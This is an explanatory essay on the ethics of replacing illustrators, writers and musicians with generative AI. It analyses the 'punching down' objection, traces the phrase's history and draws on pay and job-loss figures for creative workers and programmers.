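# The ethics of using generative AI in creative work, and the objection that it is "punching down"

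## Generative AI and how creative workers earn their living

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video on request, after training on a very large number of existing works. Many of the people who made those works sell the same kinds of thing the software now produces, such as illustrations, songs, book covers and advertising copy. Since 2022 many artists, writers and musicians have protested that developers used their work without asking and that customers now use the software instead of hiring them. Some critics call it "punching down" when well-paid people, including technology workers, use software in place of an illustrator or a musician, because they save money at the expense of someone who probably earns much less. These critics consider this worse than automating a well-paid profession.

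### Training and using a generator

Developers train a generator on existing works, which are called its training data. They need a great deal of it, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes where they get it. Much comes from the open web, where automated programs download pages. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Some have taken whole books from pirate libraries, and some buy licences from publishers and picture agencies. An image generator needs pictures paired with descriptions. One widely used collection, LAION-5B, holds nearly five billion such pairs, according to Goetze's *AI Art is Theft* (2024), a philosophical paper on the artists' protests.

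Developers train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At the start the weights are random and the output is meaningless. To train a text generator, the developer runs passages of writing through the network, which calculates how probable each possible next word is. The training program compares that prediction with the word the author wrote, then shifts the weights slightly so that the right word becomes more probable. The Copyright Office gives the example of a sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it makes the network a little more likely to predict "people" after "there are few". Repeated over an enormous number of passages, these small changes produce a general model of written language.

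Most well-known image generators work by removing noise. The developer adds random specks to a captioned picture and trains the network to predict which specks were added, so that the software can remove them. After training on enough pictures, the network can start with only specks and a caption and remove the specks step by step until a new image appears. Music generators work on the same general principles. Rightsify, a music licensing company, told the Copyright Office that 1,000 songs would be enough for a rudimentary model, but that professional-sounding music would require at least a million.

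Using the finished product requires none of this knowledge. The user types a request, called a prompt, and receives a picture, a song or a page of text, usually within a minute or so. The Congressional Research Service reports in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026) that the Copyright Office has likened this user to "a client who hires an artist" and gives only general directions. The Office made the comparison to explain why writing a prompt does not make someone the legal author of the result. It also describes the commercial position fairly, because writing a prompt is much like writing a brief for an illustrator, except that the software does the illustrator's work.

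### How the output competes with its sources

A generator can cost a writer or artist money without copying any particular book or picture. The Copyright Office reasons that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written romances in the training data, and will have more trouble finding them. Musicians can also lose money because streaming services commonly pay royalties from a shared pool, so each play of an AI-generated song leaves less for everyone else. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician with fraud over more than $10 million in royalties on thousands of AI-generated songs. They alleged that the plays were fake, but real plays would have reduced other musicians' royalties just as much.

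Generative AI can also affect artists' income by imitating their style. Copyright protects particular works but generally doesn't stop others from imitating an artist's style. People have always done this, but software does it much faster, in seconds and in any quantity. BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026) reports that Matty Burnham, a British watercolour artist, discovered in 2024 that a Pinterest account was making AI versions of Burnham's paintings and listing them through fake profiles on Shopify, Facebook and Instagram.

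Developers do not flatly deny that such competition can occur. Meta, which trains its own models, told the Copyright Office that generative AI could in theory produce works "of the same type" that compete with the originals, but argued that copyright law does not count this as harm. A new novelist also competes with older ones, and nobody thinks this gives the older ones a legal complaint.

The usual word for the effect of this competition on people is displacement, meaning the loss of work or pay because software now does their task. A translator can be displaced without being dismissed, for example when an agency that used to pay for full translations now pays a lower rate for correcting a machine's draft.

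### Commissions, fees, royalties and salaries

Few creative workers live on one kind of payment. An illustrator usually works on commission, which means a magazine or publisher orders a drawing for an agreed fee. Copywriters and translators charge by the job, the day or the word. Novelists and songwriters earn royalties, a share of the money from each sale or play, and a publisher may pay a novelist part of that share in advance. A photographer can place pictures in a stock library and collect a small sum whenever a customer licenses one. Other creative workers earn a salary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's source for employment figures, lists advertising, publications, video games, theatre and film as the main employers of art directors. Painters, sculptors and illustrators mostly work for themselves, and the Bureau's older profile, *Craft and Fine Artists*, reports that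 many also have another job.

Molly Crabapple, an artist and writer, argues that illustrators have quite different interests from the gallery artists people outside the trade tend to picture. A gallery artist might sell one piece to a rich collector for a lot of money, Crabapple told Document Journal in 2023, "whereas an illustrator makes many drawings, often for very little money". Crabapple compares the two to a fashion designer and the tailor who hems trousers. Image generators threaten illustrators much more directly, because a collector pays partly for the artist's name, while a magazine mainly needs a picture by its deadline.

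Surveys in Britain show that many artists rely on more than one source of income. CREATe, a research centre on copyright, found that visual artists had a typical self-employed income of £12,500 a year and that many took additional jobs, 46% of them outside the creative fields. About half of visual artists supplement their earnings with other work, according to ArtsProfessional's *Visual artist earnings down 40% on 2010*. Artquest, an advice service for artists, found that the share of its respondents who drew regular income from their own art fell from 49% in 2022 to 30% in 2024. These figures don't link the fall to AI in particular, and artists' earnings had been dropping for a decade before image generators reached the public.

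Commercial work can pay very well. One artist quoted by The Art Newspaper (2024) negotiated £75,000 from a big brand for three months' work, and attributed the rate to a large Instagram following. Most commercial jobs are humbler, such as a cover for a genre novel, a stock photograph of people in a meeting, or a page of copy for a hotel's website. The buyer wants competent work quickly at a modest price, and does not much mind who made it. Such jobs often pay for the work that an artist or writer cares about more. Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain in early 2025. She said in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* (2025) that most authors do not earn enough from novels alone and rely on income such as copywriting and translation, which is "rapidly drying up due to generative AI".

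If Collett is right, generative AI can reduce the number of good novels just by taking over the commercial work, such as writing brochures, that novelists rely on for income. The evidence is what novelists report about their own earnings, and a writer who loses a copywriting client cannot always know whether the client switched to AI, hired a cheaper writer, or went out of business.

### The dispute from 2022 to late 2026

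The dispute drew wide public attention in August 2022, when Jason Allen, a video game designer, won the digital arts competition at the Colorado State Fair with an image made largely in Midjourney, an image generator. Allen had spent roughly 80 hours on the entry and won $300, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair*. The argument at that stage was mostly about cheating. The fair responded the next year by requiring entrants to disclose any use of AI, according to the magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year*.

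By December 2022, AI-generated images had begun to appear on the homepage of ArtStation, a site where professional film and video game artists show their portfolios, and users protested by uploading a "No AI Art" image, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022). They posted it thousands of times within a week, according to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*. In January 2023, a group of artists sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Later that year, Crabapple and Marisa Mazria Katz, the director of a centre for art and journalism, published an open letter urging publishers not to publish AI-generated illustrations. They wrote that the generators do an illustrator's work "for a few pennies or for free".

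Part of the industry has since settled for payment. In November 2025 Warner Music ended its lawsuits against two music generators, Udio and Suno, and its agreement with Udio lets Warner's artists choose whether to license their work to the service (Copyright Alliance, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025*, 2025). Others are still in court. The Congressional Research Service reported in November 2026 that copyright owners had filed more than 150 lawsuits against AI companies in the United States. Judges have disagreed about what counts as harm to an author's market. In July a court approved the developer Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in a case over pirated books, and in September the US Department of Justice took OpenAI's side in another case. Harfield (2026) counts eight more suits in November alone in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, a digest from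 a group that represents copyright owners. On the other side, McSherry and Noble (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, warn against seeing the lawsuits as David against Goliath in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*.

Some artists are pulling back from Instagram and Facebook because of AI copies of their work and new terms of service proposed by Meta, which owns both platforms. This protest is expensive for artists who get their commissions through Instagram.

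Artists disagree about the technology. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, reanalysed survey answers from 252 practising artists in the United States. Sixty saw AI purely as a threat, 44 as purely positive, and 55 as both; the rest held neutral or mixed views. Those who had used an AI art model were nearly three times as likely to see it as both as those who had not. But the sample contained 108 painters and only six illustrators, so it is weak evidence of opinion in the trade that Crabapple thinks most exposed.

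### Developers, employers, clients and private users

"Using AI instead of artists" can describe four sorts of conduct, and a charge that fits one may miss another.

Developers collect the training data, train the models and sell access to them. Complaints about consent and payment for the works used in training apply mainly to developers, who may never have employed or commissioned an artist.

When a company replaces its staff with AI, it ends existing jobs, and it is usually possible to identify the workers affected and what they lost. Goetze cites cases in game development, film production, interior design and advertising, and notes that Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of DreamWorks Animation, has said AI might soon replace up to 90% of animation jobs. Low-paid workers in East Asia do much of that work.

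A client is someone who would otherwise have commissioned the work, such as a publisher who needs a cover or a café owner who needs a menu. When a client uses generative AI instead, an illustrator loses a commission without being dismissed, and may never know about it. Crabapple and Katz addressed their letter to such clients.

The private user makes a picture or a song for personal purposes and sells nothing. Whether that costs an artist any income depends on what the user would have done otherwise. A parent who generates a dragon for a child's birthday invitation costs a local artist £40 if the parent would have paid the artist to draw it, but costs no illustrator a job if the parent would have drawn it by hand. The same question applies to clients, though the answer is clearer for a business that has always paid for its pictures than for a parent.

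One person can belong to several of these groups. The technology worker whom critics accuse of punching down is usually a client or a private user, but may also be paid by a developer.

Economic surplus is the gain from producing something for less than it is worth to the buyer, and buyers and sellers share it. Say a drawing for the menu is worth £300 to the café owner, an illustrator would do it for as little as £180, and they agree on £240. The surplus is £120, and each gets £60. Now suppose the owner gets an equally good drawing from a generator for £10, and producing it costs the software company £1. The surplus rises to £299, of which the owner gets £290, the company gets £9 and the illustrator gets nothing. The illustrator is £60 worse off if other work worth £180 fills the time, and earns £240 less if no other work turns up.

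## The "punching down" objection and its premises

In boxing, punching down means hitting an opponent who is shorter or in a lower weight class. The figurative sense is about twenty years old, and most people know it from arguments about comedy. Critics of generative AI later borrowed the phrase and use it for several different complaints.

### From comedy to AI

Zimmer (2022), in *punching up/down*, a short history of the phrase for the American Dialect Society, traces the figurative sense to 2006. That year the American news host Keith Olbermann, whose programme had started with tiny ratings, told The New York Times that someone in that position should "punch upwards", meaning at Bill O'Reilly, a far more popular rival. O'Toole (2022), replying to Zimmer, found a half-literal example from 2002. A columnist in The Times wrote that a football manager like Brian Clough, who had hit the young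 Roy Keane in the face for passing the ball back to the goalkeeper, "punches down, not up". Keane was new to the team and could not hit back without losing his place. Clough was no taller or stronger than Keane, so "down" could only refer to rank.

Comedians took up the phrase "punching down" in December 2010, during a row over the British comedian Frankie Boyle. Richard Herring wrote that comedy should side with the weak and that "Punching downwards is just bullying." On the same day, Paul Sinha used the same test to defend Boyle, arguing that he was punching up for once. By 2013 the critic Emily Nussbaum was describing the distinction in The New Yorker as the standard way to tell a good joke from a bad one.

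A comedian who punches down has picked a target, but a programmer who generates a picture for a blog has usually not thought about illustrators. Cruelty is much of what makes such a joke wrong, so anyone who calls the use of AI "punching down" needs some other reason why it is wrong.

In November 2023, Ben Werdmuller applied the phrase to AI in *We need solidarity across creative industries*, a blog post of a few sentences. Werdmuller wrote that artists have always been in a vulnerable position and that AI products and policies "punch down on people who already struggle to live". The post also called AI art an ethical affront "across the board", so Werdmuller seems to think it would be wrong even if artists were not poor, and that their poverty makes it worse.

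The post opens with a rule that Werdmuller quotes with approval: artists and writers must stand together, and "if you wouldn't feel comfortable with your own work being replaced by algogen", you should not use generated work in other creative media. Werdmuller links the rule to a post on Tracy Durnell's website from two days earlier. "Algogen" means algorithmically generated art and text. In *AI, Algogen, and Anti-Poetry*, Bjarnason reports coming across the word in a comment by the comics publisher Iron Spike, who predicted that such art would destroy its own value because anyone could make it.

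Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, is also the source of a remark about income that critics of AI sometimes repeat. Bjarnason's *Making or using generative 'AI'*, published in October 2023, a month before Werdmuller's post, called both activities "a dick move" even if they turn out to be legal. Bjarnason warned users that "a relatively small group of mostly mid- to low-income people" would think badly of them. Willison (2023), another developer, reposted the passage the day it appeared. In context, Bjarnason mentions these people's incomes to show how mild the consequences for the user will be, and does not argue that their incomes make the conduct worse.

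Bjarnason comes closer to the "punching down" objection by arguing that AI companies and their customers behave in much the same way as the painter Roy Lichtenstein, who traced panels from comic books and sold the results for millions. The comics artists got none of the money, and some grew old in near poverty. Bjarnason thinks what Lichtenstein did was legal and should stay legal. It is a good example of a rich person profiting from a poorer one's work. But Lichtenstein did not take commissions away from the comics artists, since no publisher would have bought his paintings in place of comics. They complained of being copied without payment or respect, while an illustrator who loses a book cover to Midjourney can also complain of being replaced.

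No one person seems to have originated the objection. Werdmuller used "punch down" in passing, expecting readers to understand it, and there is no evidence that later critics took the idea from that post. People now discuss the charge that a well-paid programmer does something especially bad by generating a picture, but neither Werdmuller nor Bjarnason quite makes it. Werdmuller's sentence is about products and policies, and the rule quoted with it is addressed to artists and writers, many of whom earn little.

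### Judging one's own conduct and judging other people's

Some well-paid people make the objection about themselves. In *Not a Zero-Sum Game*, published in Uncanny Magazine, the software engineer and fantasy novelist Hana Lee describes finding a post from 2021, an AI-generated picture of a motorcycle captioned "AI art is awesome!" Lee deleted it in shame. By then Lee had heard critics say that developers trained the generators on stolen artwork, and had watched AI-written stories flood magazines until one of them, Clarkesworld, closed to submissions.

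Lee does not conclude that every use is wrong. Lee thinks someone who makes character art with a free generator for private enjoyment probably does little harm, while someone who pays for Midjourney helps its founders profit from other people's unpaid work. Lee asks users to check whether they are after profit or trying to feel superior, and whether they are hiding what they did, questions that have little to do with the artists' incomes.

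In *Why We as Programmers Shouldn't Use AI Art*, Tawhid argues that programmers should stand by illustrators, because good code is a kind of art and programmers know how it feels when someone copies their code without credit.

A programmer who adopts this as a personal rule knows most of the relevant facts, including what the picture was for, whether hiring an illustrator was ever a possibility, and how easily they could have afforded a £200 fee. A stranger who sees the picture on the programmer's website doesn't know any of this, or even whether the site's owner is a highly paid engineer or an unemployed one.

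People may also hold themselves to standards they don't impose on others. Someone who always tips 30% need not think that everyone who tips 10% is behaving badly. Despite feeling ashamed of a motorcycle picture, Lee can consistently think that most people who posted such pictures did nothing seriously wrong. To accuse them, a critic has to show that they broke a duty that applies to everyone in their position.

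Bjarnason does accuse other people, but exempts anyone who has to use AI to keep a job, and blames the employer instead. Readers who discussed the essay on the forum Tildes, in a thread titled *Making or using generative 'AI'*, wanted to narrow the charge further. The top-voted comment accepted the charge against businesses that replace employees "they can clearly afford to pay", but defended hobbyists and small independent projects. Another reader was using a generator to rough out ideas for a tattoo and planned to pay an artist for the real design. That reader would otherwise have given up on the idea rather than pay hundreds of dollars for a sketch, so the software may have brought the artist a customer.

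### The argument in numbered premises

Critics seldom set the argument out in full. A fair version runs as follows.

1. When someone uses generative AI instead of an illustrator, musician or writer, that worker loses work or pay.
2. The loss is heavier because the worker earns little.
3. The user is better off than the worker and gains little by saving the money.
4. It is wrong to cause a heavy loss to someone worse off for the sake of a small gain to oneself.
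5. So the use is wrong, or at least worse than using software in place of a well-paid worker.

Premise 1 is a factual claim, and people dispute it in two ways. Some doubt that artists as a group have lost much work to AI, which can be checked against job and pay figures. Others accept that the trade is shrinking but deny that a particular user has contributed to the decline. In the case of the reader with the tattoo, for example, no artist was going to be paid for the sketch.

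Premises 2 and 3 both depend on the idea that a given sum matters less to the buyer than to the illustrator. In the earlier example of the menu drawing, the café owner saves £230 and the illustrator loses between £60 and £240. In pounds, the owner's gain is about as large as the loss and may be much larger, so it is "little" only in this sense. If the buyer is a programmer earning £90,000 a year and the illustrator earns £15,000, the £230 saving is about 0.26% of the programmer's income, while a lost fee of £240 is 1.6% of the illustrator's.

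This comparison will persuade people who hold what philosophers call the priority view, that a loss matters more the worse off the loser is. Anyone who thinks a £240 loss matters equally whoever bears it will reject both premises. Premise 3 also leaves out everyone except the user and the worker. Part of the saving may go to the café's customers through lower prices, or to the software company, and debates about who should benefit from automation are largely about this part.

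Premise 4 supplies the moral principle, which is very broad and does not mention AI or art. A programmer who buys an espresso machine spends less at the local café, where the staff earn less than most programmers. Someone who takes wedding pictures on a phone may deprive a photographer of a job. The premises fit both cases about as well as they fit the generated picture, but few people think either person has done wrong.

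Critics could accept this result and say that well-off people should spend more on low-paid workers generally. This is consistent, but it turns the objection into a general view about how the rich should spend their money. Most critics would rather distinguish the illustrator from other low-paid workers. They may say that creative work has a special value, so losing it is worse than losing other work. Or they may point out that developers trained the software on illustrators' pictures without asking, while nothing similar happened to the café's staff. If this complaint about consent is sound, it would also be sound for a millionaire illustrator, so it does not need premise 2.

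The strong form of the conclusion is that the programmer's use of the generator is wrong. The weak form is only that it is worse than replacing a well-paid worker, which could be true even if both are permissible. The weak form also needs less support. A programmer who could replace either an illustrator or a lawyer has the same salary in both cases, so that salary doesn't affect the comparison.

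The remaining difference is the size of the losses. Professional fees are usually higher, so a lawyer on £90,000 might lose £1,500 where the illustrator loses £240. Each loses about 1.6% or 1.7% of a year's income. A critic who weighs losses in proportion to income would have to call them about equally bad, but one who gives still more weight to the poor could disagree.

### Three meanings of "down"

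The phrase "punching down" can refer to at least three faults. On the income reading, the loss falls on someone who is badly off. On the power reading, a powerful person acts on a weak one, as Clough did with Keane. On the double-standard reading, people automate other trades while expecting others to leave theirs alone. All three may seem to fit a rich programmer who generates a picture, which is probably why critics rarely separate them, but they no longer all fit when the roles are reversed.

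| Case | Income reading | Power reading | Double-standard reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer replaces an illustrator | Applies | Applies only if the illustrator depends on this client | Applies only if the programmer objects to AI that writes code |
| A poor novelist replaces a rich cover artist | Does not apply | Does not normally apply | Applies if the novelist objects to AI novels |
| An illustrator uses AI to write code | Usually does not apply | Does not normally apply | Applies if the illustrator objects to AI pictures |
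| A programmer automates programmers | Applies to low-paid juniors | Applies to managers who choose whom to replace | Does not apply if the programmer's own job is equally exposed |

The standard case is a programmer who replaces an illustrator with AI, and the objection to it is strongest on the income reading. *The AI art discourse and programming*, a blog post by a software developer, gives the example of a T-shirt design that costs $5 from a generator and $200 from an artist. A well-paid buyer would hardly notice the $195 difference. The power reading fits this case less well, because the buyer can't dismiss the artist or damage their career, and may be one of many small customers. It fits a games studio that provides half of an illustrator's income much better. But then the objection is to large clients, and it doesn't cover an engineer merely because they earn a high salary.

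It is also not always clear who is up and who is down. Writing about punching up in general, The Ethics Centre says it is easy to see who is at the top of the ladder, but increasingly difficult to rank people below that. The artist who negotiated £75,000 from a big brand has more money and a far larger public following than a junior web developer. Average salaries for each occupation don't show which of two particular people is weaker.

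As for double standards, the same developer understood why artists were upset about losing work, but was puzzled by the backlash over one T-shirt. The shirt was merchandise for the video game Terraria, and staff had approved the design without noticing that it was AI-generated. After complaints, the company withdrew the shirt, refunded every buyer and banned AI in its artists' contracts. The developer argued that programmers judge code by whether it works and is easy to maintain, and do not much care whether a person or a program wrote it. Someone who really applies that standard to their own work does not have a double standard when they judge art the same way. The developer also predicted that programmers' salaries may fall, because a customer can already use a website builder or hire several developers in India for the price of one in America.

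A novelist who earns £8,000 a year from writing and generates a cover instead of paying an artist who earns £80,000 is taking work from someone much better off. On the income reading, this is not especially bad, and a critic who weighs losses by income might even welcome it. But if the novelist has also signed a letter against AI-written books, they should not use the generator under Durnell's rule, which was written for such people. Werdmuller quotes that rule and complains about punching down in the same post, but in this case the rule and the objection lead to opposite conclusions.

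The illustrator who uses AI to write code for a portfolio website is in a similar position. Programmers usually earn more than illustrators, so the person who loses work is normally the better off of the two. But if the illustrator would otherwise have hired a freelance programmer in a poorer country, the programmer may be the worse off. A commenter on Tawhid's post suggested a rule of thumb that doesn't depend on income: people shouldn't use AI to replace the kind of work that its developers trained it on without permission. Under that rule, the illustrator has to find out whether the developers had permission to use the code in the training data.

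The double-standard charge is weakest when programmers automate programming, at least for those whose own jobs are at risk. It was easier to make in November 2022, when *Art Isn't Dead, It's Just Machine-Generated* (Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), an article for the investment firm a16z, claimed that AI would replace artists long before it replaced programmers. A programmer who believed this could promote image generators without seeing any risk to their own job. Programmers now use coding agents, which write and change software with limited supervision, in their own work. The blog post *Programming Isn't Special* contrasts them with artists, who have protested and sued, and asks why so many experienced programmers accept for code what other creative workers reject.

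The essay *The loom-maker's luddism* criticizes programmers who resist generative AI, asking, "Why was it okay to automate the filing clerk, but not the junior developer?" Its title refers to the Luddites, English textile workers who fought the use of new machines in the early nineteenth century. The essay argues that programmers are unlike the weavers because they have always built the looms. For decades they wrote software that did the work of clerks and record-keepers, and they also automated much of their own work with ready-made components and simpler programming languages.

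That is a strong argument against programmers who claim to be defending everyone's interests when they are defending their own pay, but a weaker one about what is right. If it was wrong to put filing clerks out of work without helping them, programmers who notice this only now may still be correct. Besides the charge of hypocrisy, the essay argues at length that industrial machinery made clothing far cheaper and better for everyone, and that people should campaign over who owns the machines instead of trying to stop them.

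The essay is by a trained programmer who could not find a software job and now packs meat in a grocery store, living pay cheque to pay cheque. Beginners like this programmer are the most likely to lose out when a senior engineer hands routine coding to an AI agent. If punching down is judged by income, that engineer may be punching down within a well-paid profession, which a comparison of average salaries between occupations would not show.

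### "Would you accept it yourself?"

Durnell's rule is the most practical result of this discussion because people can apply it to themselves in a few seconds. It works well against one kind of special pleading. A songwriter who calls AI music theft and then generates an album cover with AI has to explain how the two differ, and will often find no difference.

The word "comfortable" is the first problem with using this as a general test of right and wrong. A journalist and musician who wrote about AI for Fortune (2023) had used a generated picture on a flyer, and then asked whether the right response was to give up AI altogether. Software might one day copy the journalist's own music, and the journalist "would not be happy about it". But people are unhappy about many things that they do not consider wrong. A baker is not happy when a second bakery opens across the street. If nobody could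 do to others what they would dislike having done to their own trade, hardly anyone could buy from a cheaper competitor, let alone use AI. A better question is whether the user would have a fair complaint in the artist's place, but answering it requires already knowing what makes a complaint fair.

The rule is also easiest to satisfy for the people the "punching down" objection is aimed at. A programmer with large savings may sincerely say, "Automate me, I'll retire early." The rule would then allow that programmer to generate any number of illustrations, but would forbid a novelist who earns £8,000 a year and is anxious about being replaced from generating even one. The programmer could instead imagine being replaced while living on an illustrator's income and savings. That gives a more sensible answer, but only because it brings back the income reading, which the rule was meant to avoid.

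A person who fails the test can resolve the inconsistency in two ways. The songwriter can stop generating album covers or stop objecting to AI music, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the first. The Fortune journalist was tempted to refuse AI from then on, but remembered that the band Queen had promised never to use synthesizers and eventually used them.

Durnell's rule is also limited in scope, since it covers only "other creative mediums". It would allow a painter to hope that robots soon replace dishwashers and hotel cleaners, who may earn less than painters do. Tawhid broadens the scope by counting programmers as artists, but dishwashers and filing clerks are still excluded, and anyone who wants to exclude them has to explain why creative work deserves more protection.

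The rule makes more sense as a pact among creative workers. If novelists commission human illustrators, and illustrators hire human copywriters for their websites, each group keeps some work that it would otherwise lose to software. Members can ask each other to keep to the pact without proving that every use of AI is wrong, much as union members can ask each other not to cross a picket line. Durnell's appeal to "solidarity" suggests such a pact. But a pact binds only people who have joined it and get something in return, and a programmer who generates a picture for a blog has usually neither joined nor benefited.

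## What has happened to the jobs and pay of artists and programmers

Critics who make the "punching down" objection assume that artists earn much less than the programmers who use AI, and that AI has taken work from artists. Official statistics support the first assumption for most illustrators, though there are many exceptions. There is also good evidence that freelance writers, translators and designers have lost work since 2022. But AI has also become very good at writing code, and young programmers now have more trouble finding a first job. The idea that AI harms only poorly paid workers was more plausible in 2022 than it is at the end of 2026.

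### Official pay figures

The median wage for software developers in the United States was $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The Bureau groups illustrators with painters and sculptors, and its *Craft and Fine Artists* gives a median of $55,490 for the group, so developers earn almost two and a half times as much. The median for writers was $73,690 in May 2023, according to the Bureau's *Writers and Authors*.

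| Occupation | Median yearly wage, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Software developers | $135,980 |
| Art directors | $114,850 |
| Special effects artists and animators | $102,030 |
| Computer programmers | $100,390 |
| Writers and authors (May 2023) | $73,690 |
| Graphic designers | $62,960 |
| Painters, sculptors and illustrators | $55,490 |
| All occupations | $50,980 |
| Photographers | $44,660 |

Salaried illustrators belong to a group whose median pay is about 9% above the median for all American occupations. Animators and special effects artists have a slightly higher median than computer programmers, whom the Bureau counts separately from software developers.

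Pay also varies a great deal within each occupation. According to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 27-1013.00*, a page in an American careers database, a quarter of painters, sculptors and illustrators earn $37,560 or less, and a quarter earn $83,200 or more. The top tenth earn at least $144,210, which is more than the median developer earns, while the lowest-paid tenth of developers earn less than $82,460. A randomly chosen developer therefore probably earns more than a randomly chosen salaried illustrator, but this is far from certain.

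Musicians' pay is harder to compare because the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports it by the hour. The Bureau's *Musicians and Singers* gives a median of $42.45 in May 2024. *Musicians and Singers Pay* (2026), from Wagedex, a site that republishes the Bureau's data, gives $47.80 for a year later. At the newer rate, a musician who worked forty hours a week all year would earn about $99,000. Hardly any work that much, and many find only part-time or occasional work and go for long periods without any. Someone with ten paid hours a week for fifty weeks would earn $23,900.

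These wage statistics omit the self-employed. That makes little difference for software developers, who mostly have employers, but 58% of craft and fine artists and 47% of musicians work for themselves. The Bureau counted 169,800 musicians' jobs in 2024, while the wage data published by Wagedex cover only 36,180. The median for illustrators likewise covers only the salaried minority and leaves out most of the people critics have in mind, who draw book covers and magazine pictures for a fee. The Bureau notes that established self-employed artists may earn more than salaried ones. Others charge only a token fee while they build a reputation.

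British surveys do include freelancers, and their results are much lower. CREATe's figure for visual artists' self-employed work was £12,500. Musicians earned an average of £20,700 from music in the 2023 Musicians' Census, a survey by the Musicians' Union and the charity Help Musicians. A 2022 survey for the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects copying fees for British writers, found that people who spent most of their working time writing earned a median of £7,000 from it, down from £12,330 in 2006. Authors' incomes had therefore almost halved, even before adjusting for inflation, by the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

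The gap between an author's £7,000 and a developer's salary doesn't show that the developer is many times richer. The salary is nearly always a whole income from a full-time job, while the £7,000 excludes any teaching, editing or office work, as well as a partner's earnings. Some authors who earn £7,000 from their books live comfortably, and others need it to pay the rent. Data on household income and savings would better show how badly off they are, but most surveys of creative workers mainly cover earnings from creative work.

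### Job losses in American creative industries

The United States has lost more than 200,000 jobs in media, film and the arts in four years, about 50,000 of them in the latest year, according to *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026), an analysis by an economics writer. Media employment had previously fallen this hard for this long only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there is no general recession now. Film, television and sound recording account for nearly half of the losses. The film and television industry alone has lost more than 100,000 jobs, almost a third of its total, and written publishing has lost more than 70,000.

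Politano does not attribute all of this to AI. Newspapers and magazines have been cutting jobs for decades. In Hollywood, studios have merged, companies have moved production abroad, and viewers have turned from films and television to social media videos. Employers have reasons to keep quiet about any use of AI. They fear a public backlash, and they could weaken their copyright in a film or book by admitting that software made part of it.

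Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts industry is losing jobs while in-person entertainment keeps growing. One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, since it can generate a song or a video but cannot perform at a wedding. However, the same pattern could be expected without AI. Politano describes how musicians came to depend on concerts after file-sharing and then streaming destroyed much of the income from records, long before AI could generate a song. Four years ago, theatres and concert halls were also still recovering from the pandemic, which makes their growth since then look stronger.

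Graphic design is a better test of AI's effect on jobs than publishing because its employment had been fairly stable before the recent fall. But the suddenness of the fall doesn't show that AI caused it, since interest rates and advertising budgets changed in the same years. In film, the writers' and actors' strikes of 2023 stopped most American production for months.

These job counts also cover a different group from the one in the "punching down" objection. They cover whole industries, so they include a studio's accountant but normally leave out an illustrator who works alone at home. Many of the lost jobs in film were well paid. The figures are strong evidence that American media companies employ fewer people than before, but they don't show much about what has happened to a freelance illustrator who earns £12,500 a year.

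### What artists report about lost work

In a 2026 survey by the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, 46% of the 549 respondents said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. More than half said their income from illustration had fallen over the past twelve months, and 22% said it had fallen by more than half. The fullest published account of the survey is *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 新京报 based on a report in the British trade magazine The Bookseller.

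Some 62% of respondents to the same survey had received AI-generated pictures from clients as part of a brief, and clients had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw such a picture. About three in ten had been pressed to accept a lower fee, and 27% had faced shorter deadlines. According to Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, comics artists reported losing jobs to AI and being hired to redraw or polish its output. Such work may pay much less than an original drawing.

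Among illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, more than half estimated the past year's loss at £2,500 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. The typical visual artist earns £12,500 a year, so a loss of £2,500 is a fifth of their annual earnings. Respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group were more likely to have lost work to AI (60%, compared with 36% of the others).

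The 46% is probably too high for all British illustrators, because respondents chose whether to take part. *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators' call for responses, asked people to complete the survey and pass it on to other illustrators, agents, teachers and graduates. It mentioned reduced fees, shorter deadlines and unauthorised use of artists' work before asking about them, and said the Association would use the answers in campaigns and in talks with the government. It also invited replies from people AI had not affected, but they had less reason to spend ten minutes on the form. If illustrators who had lost work were twice as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be about 30%.

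The same problem affects the rise from 32% to 46%. The Association did not follow a fixed group of illustrators from year to year, so some of the increase may come from a change in who answered. An increase is still believable. In 2024, a survey of 787 members by the Society of Authors, another British trade body, had already found that a quarter of illustrators and a third of translators had lost work to AI, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. The Association of Illustrators warns against blaming everything on AI, because the economy is weak and clients have been cutting creative budgets for years.

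PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports on a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, which about 600 of its estimated 3,000 members answered. Of those respondents, 58% said they had lost work to generative AI. The share among all members could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 2,400 had lost work, to 92%, if all of them had. Respondents also licensed 65% fewer commissioned images than the year before, yet their income rose by 10%.

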